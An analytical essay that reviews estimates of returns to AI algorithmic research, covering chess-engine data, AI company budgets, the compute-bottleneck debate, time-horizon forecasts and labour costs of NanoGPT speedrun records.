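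Scale matters too, because some methods save much more compute in large models than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments and surveyed other work, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas the 2024 estimate for language models implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

The methods add further uncertainty. Some of these estimates come from statistical models that assume all companies have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who works on the same questions, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found. Simple trend lines avoid the assumption, but they are often based on a handful of AI models, and some have implied absurd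 rates such as 30,000-fold a year.

Epoch AI still thinks algorithms probably improve several-fold a year, because different methods show fast progress, as does a direct comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, which came out years earlier, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap in scores corresponds to a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Benchmark gains may overstate general progress, since developers can tune a model to the tests.

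An estimate of r should use measures of output and effort that cover the same work. A company's research staff includes people who build datasets and people who do post-training. Dividing the rate of pretraining improvement by the growth of the whole staff leaves out part of the staff's output, so the estimate of r is too low.

### Estimates from chess and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, the chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update raises its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. That gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, a shared network for trying out proposed changes.

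Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the naive method of dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ because the naive method assumes that the growth in testing explains all of the growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that, helped by its jump in 2020, but the model implies that such a pace cannot last.

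For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject. Two are branches of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error). The others are SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

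Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, later repeated the exercise for three branches of AI and added language models. They measured research effort by counting papers, to give more weight to productive researchers, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

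| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | papers | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The chess interval in the table follows from the standard error. The other intervals depend partly on what the researchers assumed before they looked at the data. Erdil and colleagues began with a 90% range for r of 0.03 to 37.5 and narrowed it to 0.82–2.42 for computer vision using a single growth rate. They warn that such intervals assume the formula is correct, which one data point cannot test.

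Researchers disagree about which row is most relevant to AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess, because its data are the best. Forethought considers computer vision more relevant to the most advanced AI systems, even though its data are much poorer. Chess seems more reliable for studying how effort and progress interact, since only its data are detailed enough to test the formula. It is less useful for estimating the value of r, because chess programmers have a much narrower range of possible improvements to choose from than AI researchers do.

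Forethought also adjusts estimates of r, such as 1.4 for computer vision, for what they leave out. It argues that post-training and faster operation could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which measures of efficiency only partly capture, could plausibly double it again. As an outside check, it divides a median improvement of 28% a year across many families of algorithms by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. Its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. The upper half of that range has little direct support, because the factors of two are judgements and few people with programming jobs or computer science degrees do research on algorithms.

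The most recent estimate is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates gains in efficiency from growth in the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Most of these authors care whether r is above or below 1 because, in their models, that decides whether fully automated research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The threshold matters much less for a one-time increase in effort, since a permanent doubling eventually multiplies A by 1.9 if r is 0.9 and by 2.1 if r is 1.1.

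### From raw growth rates to r

Ho and Whitfill also estimate r from the growth of a single company, which makes it easy to see what the result depends on. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold a year). For algorithmic efficiency they use 1.1, or threefold a year. They combine the two inputs according to their shares of research spending, which they put at 67% for compute and 33% for staff:

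r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

They consider compute shares between 59% and 75% plausible, and r varies only from 0.93 to 0.99 across that range. It depends much more on what counts as effort. Measuring effort by staff alone raises r to 1.3, and measuring it by compute alone lowers r to 0.85. Using the number of papers gives 1.9, which corresponds to effort growing only 1.8-fold a year.

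The table repeats the calculation with low, middle and high rates of algorithmic progress. The last column gives the limit on the time lead from a permanent doubling of effort, if the measure in that row captures all research effort and keeps growing at the same rate.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | r if A grows 1.6-fold a year | r if 3-fold | r if 10-fold | Limit on the lead from a doubling |
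|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.8-fold | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 14 months |
| OpenAI staff | 2.3-fold | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10 months |
| OpenAI staff and compute | 3.2-fold | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7 months |
| OpenAI compute | 3.7-fold | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 months |

The values of r differ by a factor of ten, and the rate of algorithmic progress explains more of this difference than the measure of effort does. Similarly, in Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether automated research could sustain its own acceleration, compared with 24% for knowing everything else.

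The limit on the lead varies much less, from six to fourteen months, because it depends only on how fast effort grows. The disputed rate of algorithmic progress is therefore not the main obstacle to estimating how much time a doubling of effort could gain in the long run. That rate determines how much better the algorithms would be at the end of those months.

None of the measures of effort is quite right, because OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, and a count of papers about language models leaves out work in neighbouring fields. The transformer, for instance, relies on "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, a broader measure of effort would grow more slowly than OpenAI's own inputs,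 and r would be higher. If total effort doubled every year, for example, the threefold rate would give an r of 1.6. They also mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful, because nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models.

The periods do not match well either. The threefold rate agrees with measurements that end in 2023, while the growth in OpenAI's inputs runs to 2025. Ho and Whitfill assume that progress has been constant throughout, but they concede that the evidence for this is weak and that reasoning models may have sped it up. Their calculation for OpenAI also uses a form of the naive method, which gave an answer three times too high for Stockfish. Nobody has comparably detailed data to check the method on language models.

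### Whether researchers or chips deserve the credit

Staff and compute grew together at AI companies, so the same history fits very different explanations of the progress. In the OpenAI example, if researchers produced all the progress and the extra chips none, doubling the number of researchers would eventually multiply A by 2.5. If researchers and chips contributed in proportion to spending, the return on researchers alone would be a third of 0.96, or 0.32, and doubling their number would raise A by only 24%. If the extra chips produced all the progress, doubling the number of researchers would have no effect. The time lead could be at most ten months in the first case, a little over two months in the second, and zero in the third.

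When Ho and Whitfill multiply their estimates by labour's share of one third, all of them fall below 1, including the estimate of 1.9 for language models. They derive that share from OpenAI's 2024 budget, counting $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, then adjusting for stock awards and a wider range of research costs. Denain and Wu later put research and development compute for the same year at about $5 billion, which suggests that labour's share may have been smaller.

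Growing compute can also raise the measured output. Whenever companies moved to larger models, researchers could look for improvements that work only at the new size. Forethought acknowledges that this supply of new, easy ideas would stop if compute stopped growing, and that returns might then diminish more steeply than in the past. Chan and colleagues likewise expect the historical data to overstate r for a world where the stock of chips is fixed or grows slowly. Epoch AI had raised this possibility in its summary of the chess and software estimates, noting that hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

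Forethought replies with the workarounds described earlier (experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, and some research needs few large experiments). It adds that small experiments can replace large ones. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when compute is fixed, based on its judgement of how well the workarounds would perform. Multiplying by labour's share of one third instead would have lowered the range further, to about 0.3–1.3. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 only partly supports the reply, because it is easier to predict how a known design will behave at a larger size than which of many new designs will be best at that size.

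A funder who pays for researchers but not for chips needs to know how much of the progress came from each. In this example, the long-run gain from that funding could be anywhere from zero to ten months. The distinction does not matter to a company that increases its staff and its chips by the same percentage.

### What history shows about the first few years

Researchers can estimate r from a record of steady growth, but that record contains almost no information about λ, which governs how soon added effort improves efficiency. To measure λ separately, they need data from periods when effort changed and efficiency had not yet adjusted to the change.

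λ and β are hard to separate in the American productivity data because productivity and the number of researchers moved together so closely over 67 years (their correlation is 0.974). Erdil and colleagues estimate that the series is worth about three independent observations for this purpose. The fitted λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Six of the hundred reruns with resampled data gave a negative λ, which would mean that additional research slows progress.

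Studies of AI usually have only one average growth rate to work with. Erdil and colleagues' median estimate of λ in computer vision is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates and get 1.40. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to the lack of data, but hope that the ratio r is still reasonably accurate. λ cannot be measured separately in Tadepalli's model either, so he works only with ratios. Ratios are enough to answer his question about automated research in the long run, but not to estimate how much a 10% increase in effort would achieve by next year.

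Chess is the exception, because testing on Fishtest did not follow the same curve as the program's efficiency. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. They find significant evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), and including this effect in the model slightly improved its predictions of the last fifth of the data. With a λ of 0.39, 10% more effort speeds up progress by 3.8%, a doubling speeds it up by 31%, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.5 times as fast. These figures are the closest thing in the historical record to a direct measurement of the immediate speed-up.

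There are two reasons to be careful with these estimates. First, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so testing and progress could rise together even if the extra tests achieve little. Economists would normally deal with this by finding an event that affected progress only by changing the amount of testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for one without success, and they say the bias could go in either direction. Second, the number of tests measures experiments, not the number of developers. If the number of developers did not rise along with the tests, 0.39 is the response to experiments alone, and the response to a joint increase in developers and experiments would be larger.

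Evidence from other fields also suggests that λ is below 1. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs at a given time.

The remaining uncertainty about λ has a large effect on near-term results. If total effort grows 3.2-fold a year, as in the combined OpenAI measure, permanently doubling both staff and chips gives a lead after one year of 59 days for a λ of 0.25, 87 days for the chess value of 0.39, and 165 days for a λ of 1. In all three cases, the lead approaches a limit of about seven months.

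All of these series record gradual growth, so they are most useful for estimating the effects of permanent increases between 10% and a doubling. One researcher's effect is far too small to show up in them. A sudden tenfold increase would leave managers no time to hire people, install chips and reorganize the work, whereas at the OpenAI rate effort takes two years to rise that much. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the formula for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and that it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it would predict unlimited progress within five minutes, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

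Ho and Whitfill conclude that little more can be learned from analyzing the existing data. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. With random budgets, promising ideas would no longer tend to get more funding, and compute would vary while the number of researchers stayed the same.

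## Company data: whether researchers or computing power limits progress

Prices make it possible to separate the contributions of researchers and chips, which growth rates alone do not. Over the past decade, computation has become far cheaper relative to the pay of AI researchers. In response, a company that can easily replace researchers' work with experiments would move much of its budget to chips, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions would have little use for extra chips without extra people. The size of the shift therefore indicates σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips.

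### Inferring σ from budgets

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company gets whatever research effort it wants at the lowest possible cost. With the constant-elasticity function, this implies:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

E/L is experimental compute per employee, w is the cost of an employee, and p is the price of a unit of compute. σ is how strongly compute per employee responds to relative prices.

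Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries. At σ = 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per employee, and the split of its budget between compute and salaries does not change. At σ = 0.5, it uses only 3.2 times as much, so its compute spending per dollar of salaries falls by about two thirds. At σ = 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and compute spending per dollar of salaries rises tenfold. So when an input gets cheaper, its share of the budget grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

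Whitfill and Wu asked whether automated research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. In their model, this requires r to exceed 1 if σ is above 1, and r times labour's share to exceed 1 if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Four companies, 2014–2024

Their data cover Google's DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the periods listed add up to 25.

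Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include everyone from researchers to salespeople. This doesn't distort the results if researchers made up a constant share of staff. Whitfill and Wu calculated pay by dividing total staff costs by headcount where DeepMind and OpenAI had published accounts, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on the rental rates of graphics chips at each company's cloud provider, adjusted for the chips' speed, but had to guess which chips each company was using.

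Experimental compute is the weakest measure. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models in a given year and assumed that experiments used one third as much. They took this ratio from a report by the news site The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI point to a far higher ratio. If the true ratio was constant, this error would not affect the total-compute estimate of σ, because it would change only the constant in the equation, but a ratio that changed over time would distort the results.

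### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ once for each of their definitions of E. E is all experimental compute in the total-compute version, and experimental compute divided by training compute in the frontier-experiments version.

When the model uses total compute, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make chips and researchers good substitutes. When it uses frontier experiments instead, σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. Simulations that allow for errors in the underlying data raise the standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42, but the two results still conflict.

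The contradiction comes from the price of an experiment. If the price of compute halves while the largest training runs grow eightfold, a frontier-size experiment costs four times as much. In the data, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, but frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Over the same period, salaries' share of research spending fell and compute's share rose. This shift implies a σ above 1 if the compute input is measured as total compute, which was getting cheaper, but below 1 if it is measured as frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive.

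Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with total compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
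| Local wages in place of company pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses a possible confusion of cause and effect. If researchers became more productive, companies might pay them more and also give them more chips, even if researchers and chips could not replace each other. Local wages for skilled workers affect what a company has to pay its researchers but probably not how AI research works, so Whitfill and Wu used those wages to isolate the effect of pay.

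They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is generous for the total-compute version. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, and the estimate from data since 2020 is within one standard error of 1. The finding that researchers and chips are good substitutes thus depends on how compute prices are calculated and which period is used.

### How far to trust the estimates

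A more basic problem with the frontier-experiments result is that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, because Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute at one third of training compute in every year. The estimate of σ therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with relative pay at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio of experimental to training compute changed a lot.

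The data also don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu note that the data for the total-compute version are somewhat better. But they also note that if this version were correct, adding training compute to its regression should not change σ, and it changes σ completely. This result is weaker evidence against that version than it seems, because they calculated experimental compute from training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and adding it could shift the estimate even if total compute were the right measure.

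The method also assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price. But fast-growing companies can train and manage only so many new people, whatever they pay. If that limit tightened as they grew, adding researchers became harder in ways that pay did not reflect. Companies would then have bought chips because they could not absorb more staff, and the total-compute estimate would be too high.

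Customer demand could bias the estimate in the same direction. Since ChatGPT's release, companies have had commercial reasons to train larger models. Whitfill and Wu's method counts part of any increase in training compute as experimental compute, even if the company bought the chips to make a better product. Prices are also uncertain, because some AI companies get chips through partnerships with investors and may not pay ordinary rental rates, and because much of their researchers' pay is in shares whose value has risen sharply.

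Another correction would move the total-compute estimate of σ from 2.58 towards 1, though not below it. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper to run, the effective price of experimental compute fell faster than the rental price, and its effective quantity grew faster than the measured quantity. When trends are steady, this adds the same amount to the two growth rates whose ratio gives σ, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

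Whitfill and Wu list further limitations: their data cover only four companies, they treat all workers as equally good, and the constant-elasticity function may be wrong. With so few companies, even the standard errors are unreliable. Nobody has since published a better estimate using data from AI companies. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still described experimental compute as only a possible bottleneck. They named the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and AI agents as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could help resolve. Tadepalli leaves the question of how compute is divided between research uses to future work.

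### The estimate for the whole American economy

Another estimate of σ comes from research and development (R&D) in general. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how far American researchers and their equipment could replace each other between 1968 and 2019. They counted everything from computers to telescopes and particle accelerators as R&D capital. They calculated the stock of this capital by adding up past investment, assuming it loses 15% of its value each year. They measured research output by patent applications.

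Growiec and colleagues find a σ of 0.7–0.8, significantly below 1. The stock of R&D capital grew by 3.4% a year, faster than the number of researchers, which grew by 2.1%. But researchers also became about 1% more productive each year, while the productivity of capital fluctuated without a similar trend. They estimate that the effective supply of capital lagged behind that of labour and held research back. They conclude that finding ideas required more sophisticated equipment, not that ideas became harder to find as such, and that hiring more researchers would not necessarily make up for a lack of equipment.

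If this σ applied to AI, and labour's share of research spending were one third, an unlimited number of researchers with a fixed stock of chips could raise research effort by a factor of 2.6 to 5.1. Unlike most estimates of σ, which come from ordinary production, this one covers research. Patents are a questionable measure of ideas because companies may have become more willing to apply for them, though Growiec and colleagues got largely similar results using breakthrough patents and productivity growth. The larger problem is that researchers often can't substitute for specialized laboratory equipment, such as a telescope, whereas AI researchers can often redesign an experiment to use fewer chips.

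### The dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Epoch AI and Tom Davidson of Forethought disagreed about how tightly compute limits AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing as a guide. It argues that, at that value, software progress driven by AI researchers would stall before efficiency improved tenfold if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

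Epoch AI gives two further reasons to expect a strong limit. First, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as Epoch AI concedes, does not show how far researchers could replace them. Second, programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades, with code libraries and more recently with AI tools, yet science has not sped up dramatically. This is evidence about how research tasks depend on one another, and only indirectly about computing power. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low-quality and says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

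In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1, based on the maximum speed-up that different values imply. At about the manufacturing value, with equal weights on labour and compute, progress could never become more than six times as fast as today, even with trillions of AI researchers far more capable than any human. He finds any maximum below ten times implausible and is sceptical of one below thirty, because so many researchers could optimize every part of the software and get far more out of each experiment, options that unlimited workers in a washing-machine factory wouldn't have.

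Davidson's argument depends on an intuition about a situation that nobody has observed, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Much of his disagreement with Epoch AI may therefore be about emphasis, and he is unsure whether they differ on the final conclusion.

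The extent to which computing power limits progress depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their frontier-experiments version as a multiplier. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of the largest model, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant multiplier does not affect σ, but if researchers keep getting better at extrapolation, they can run more useful experiments without any new chips. Davidson also counts on better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need, but Epoch AI has cautioned that progress elsewhere in software may not reduce it substantially. For example, an architecture that answers queries with half the compute does not necessarily halve the compute needed to test the next one.

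If E means total compute, the company data fit a σ of 0.7 poorly. With that σ, chips' share of research spending should have fallen as chips became cheaper, but in Whitfill and Wu's data it rose. This conflict disappears if E means frontier experiments. Anyone who argues that compute strongly limits progress therefore has to show that large experiments are essential, not just that experiments use compute.

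For increases of up to tenfold in the number of researchers, though, Epoch AI's and Davidson's estimates give similar results. With labour's share at one third, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would raise research effort 1.7-fold at a σ of 0.7, 1.9-fold at 0.83 and 2.2-fold at 1. The results differ more for much larger increases. Davidson thinks the value of σ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown more than a thousandfold, but with his equal weights, a thousandfold increase already raises research effort 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

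### If compute were the only research input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow if experimental compute alone determined the pace of algorithmic research. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

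In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms follow Jones's formula with E in place of R. Once growing compute and depletion are in balance, A grows r times as fast as E, so:

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

ε is the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the right-hand side is ε × (1 + r) times that rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

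This works only if ε stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested that assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The slope implies an ε of about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%. The line flattens somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

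The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening in the open models is real, the delays would be longer. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

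In the same model, with the paper's r of 0.95 (from Ho and Whitfill), permanently doubling experimental compute would eventually lengthen the time horizon by about 35%. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, that is a three-month lead. The model leaves out researchers, so adding more has no effect in it. The steady growth of compute and time horizons doesn't justify leaving them out, because staff numbers also grew throughout the period.

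When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They appear to have swapped the weights, giving labour 0.67, which is the figure Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. Correcting this would bring the slowdown closer to 50%. Either way, the result measures the effect of slower compute growth, so the small change from adding researchers does not mean that they contribute little. The model also relies on a steady trend in time horizons, but the trend has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Unless compute growth sped up by as much, something other than compute contributed to the acceleration.

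### Adding researchers alone, or researchers and chips

The table shows the effect of permanently increasing the number of researchers under different values of σ, with the path of experimental compute unchanged. The figures are based on the assumptions that labour's share is one third and that research effort would otherwise grow 3.2-fold a year, the combined rate for OpenAI. The leads are for algorithms and are long-run limits.

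| σ | Basis | Research effort with twice the researchers | With 10 times | Limit on the lead, twice the researchers | Limit, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 1.00 | 1.00 | none | none |
| 0.7 | Epoch AI; low end of Growiec and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.73 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's range | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2 months | 7 months |
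| 1 | High end of Davidson's range | 1.26 | 2.15 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, total compute | 1.30 | 3.18 | 3 months | 12 months |
| Any | Researchers and experimental compute together | 2.00 | 10.00 | 7 months | 24 months |

For small additions of researchers, σ again hardly matters. Adding 10% more researchers raises research effort by 3.2% or 3.3% at every value of σ in the table except zero, and still by 2.4% at a σ of 0.1. With the λ of 0.39 from computer chess, a 3.2% rise in research effort speeds up progress by a little over 1%. If chips also increase by 10%, progress speeds up by nearly 4%. If labour's share were one fifth instead of one third, the gain from extra researchers would be about 40% smaller.

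With a doubling, the lack of chips eliminates more than half of the possible lead at any value of σ. A σ of exactly zero, where extra researchers are useless, is implausible for a whole company, because some research, including much of the work on data and faster code, needs no large experiments. But σ may be close to zero for a funder whose researchers all work on methods that can only be tested at full scale.

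σ begins to matter with a tenfold increase in researchers, which would have to come mostly from AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs agents as a separate input from experimental compute, and a shortage of either could hold research back. Ho and Whitfill also mention a variant of Jones's formula by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of algorithms limits how much any amount of research can achieve at once. It would reduce the early gains from a sudden tenfold increase even if chips were plentiful, but it is harder to estimate than the original.

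If researchers and compute grow in proportion, and the new chips go to experiments, it doesn't matter how well one input can substitute for the other. But AI companies usually make their training runs larger when they get more compute. Suppose only experiments near the size of the largest run are informative, and a company doubles that run along with its staff and experimental compute. It could then run only as many informative experiments as before. Its models would improve because of the larger run, but with σ near zero, its algorithms would improve no faster.

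## Experiments on small models: what added effort buys when it can be measured

AI companies don't publish how much effort each improvement in their algorithms took, but outsiders can measure this for small language models. They set a target, such as a certain accuracy in predicting text, and count the hours people spend finding faster ways to reach it. Test runs are cheap, and when contributors publish their code, anyone can check how much time each change saved.

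### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of this kind comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), like the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Contestants train it on a fixed collection of web text with eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Contestants may change the model's design, the training procedure and the code.

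Training took 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, 82 successive records had cut the time to under 90 seconds. At the 2024 rental price Gundlach uses, a run that short costs less than a dollar. He estimates that nearly all the speedup came from doing fewer operations, so training time is a good measure of algorithmic efficiency here.

Progress in the contest has been much faster than in the field as a whole because contestants began by catching up with published research. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. The records since early 2025 are therefore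 the best guide to how much effort new research takes.

### The cost of a 1% improvement

In a July 2026 study, METR estimated how much human labour the records had taken. It interviewed two contributors, who together held 25 of the 82 records, and asked them about six of these in detail. They reported 5 to 40 hours per record, and 142 hours in total for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

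METR also had an AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how many hours the record took. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% improvement. They were too low for the six records with reported hours, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, roughly a junior AI researcher's pay, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. All the records together took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

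Before record 19, in January 2025, each 1% improvement had cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly using methods that other people had paid to develop. The later twelvefold increase in cost therefore doesn't show how quickly ideas run out. After record 19, the cost hardly changed, even as training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5.

In Jones's formula, constant effort per 1% improvement means the depletion parameter β is close to zero. If that were true in general, extra effort would speed up progress by the same factor for as long as the extra effort lasted. METR doubts that the effort per 1% would stay constant over a wider range. The contributors said good ideas were getting rarer, but their tools and intuition had improved at the same time. The evidence for constant effort is also weak, because Opus 4.6's estimates of effort agree poorly with the contributors' own. For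 one record that took 40 hours by the contributor's account, it estimated about 7. If its estimates also missed a gradual rise in effort, the effort per 1% would look more constant than it was.

The $2,500 is probably too low for new research. It leaves out the work behind the papers that contestants used and the time of people who tried but never set a record. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussions. Spread over his 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours reported for the six records. METR also ignores the cost of chips, but this matters less because the two contributors had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing time, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

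Even so, the equivalent of only about half a full-time researcher made training in the speedrun 2.3 times as fast between January 2025 and April 2026. If 5,000 researchers at a company tripled algorithmic efficiency in a year, each 1% improvement would take about 90,000 hours of work. The comparison is crude, since companies also work on new capabilities, reliability and much larger models. But it shows that we can't use the labour needed for an improvement in the speedrun to estimate what a frontier company would need.

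### What another $100,000 would buy

At $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time, $100,000 buys 40 cuts and pays for about 670 hours of work, or four months of one person's time. Each cut applies to the time that remains, so together they reduce training time to 0.99^40, or 67%, of its earlier value. Training time would fall from the 85.6 seconds of record 78 to 57 seconds, and algorithmic efficiency would be 1.5 times as high.

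The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest costs that METR considers.

| Labour cost of a 1% improvement | Improvements from $100,000 | Training time afterwards | Gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 31 seconds | 2.7-fold |
| $2,500 | 40 | 57 seconds | 1.5-fold |
| $10,000 | 10 | 77 seconds | 1.1-fold |

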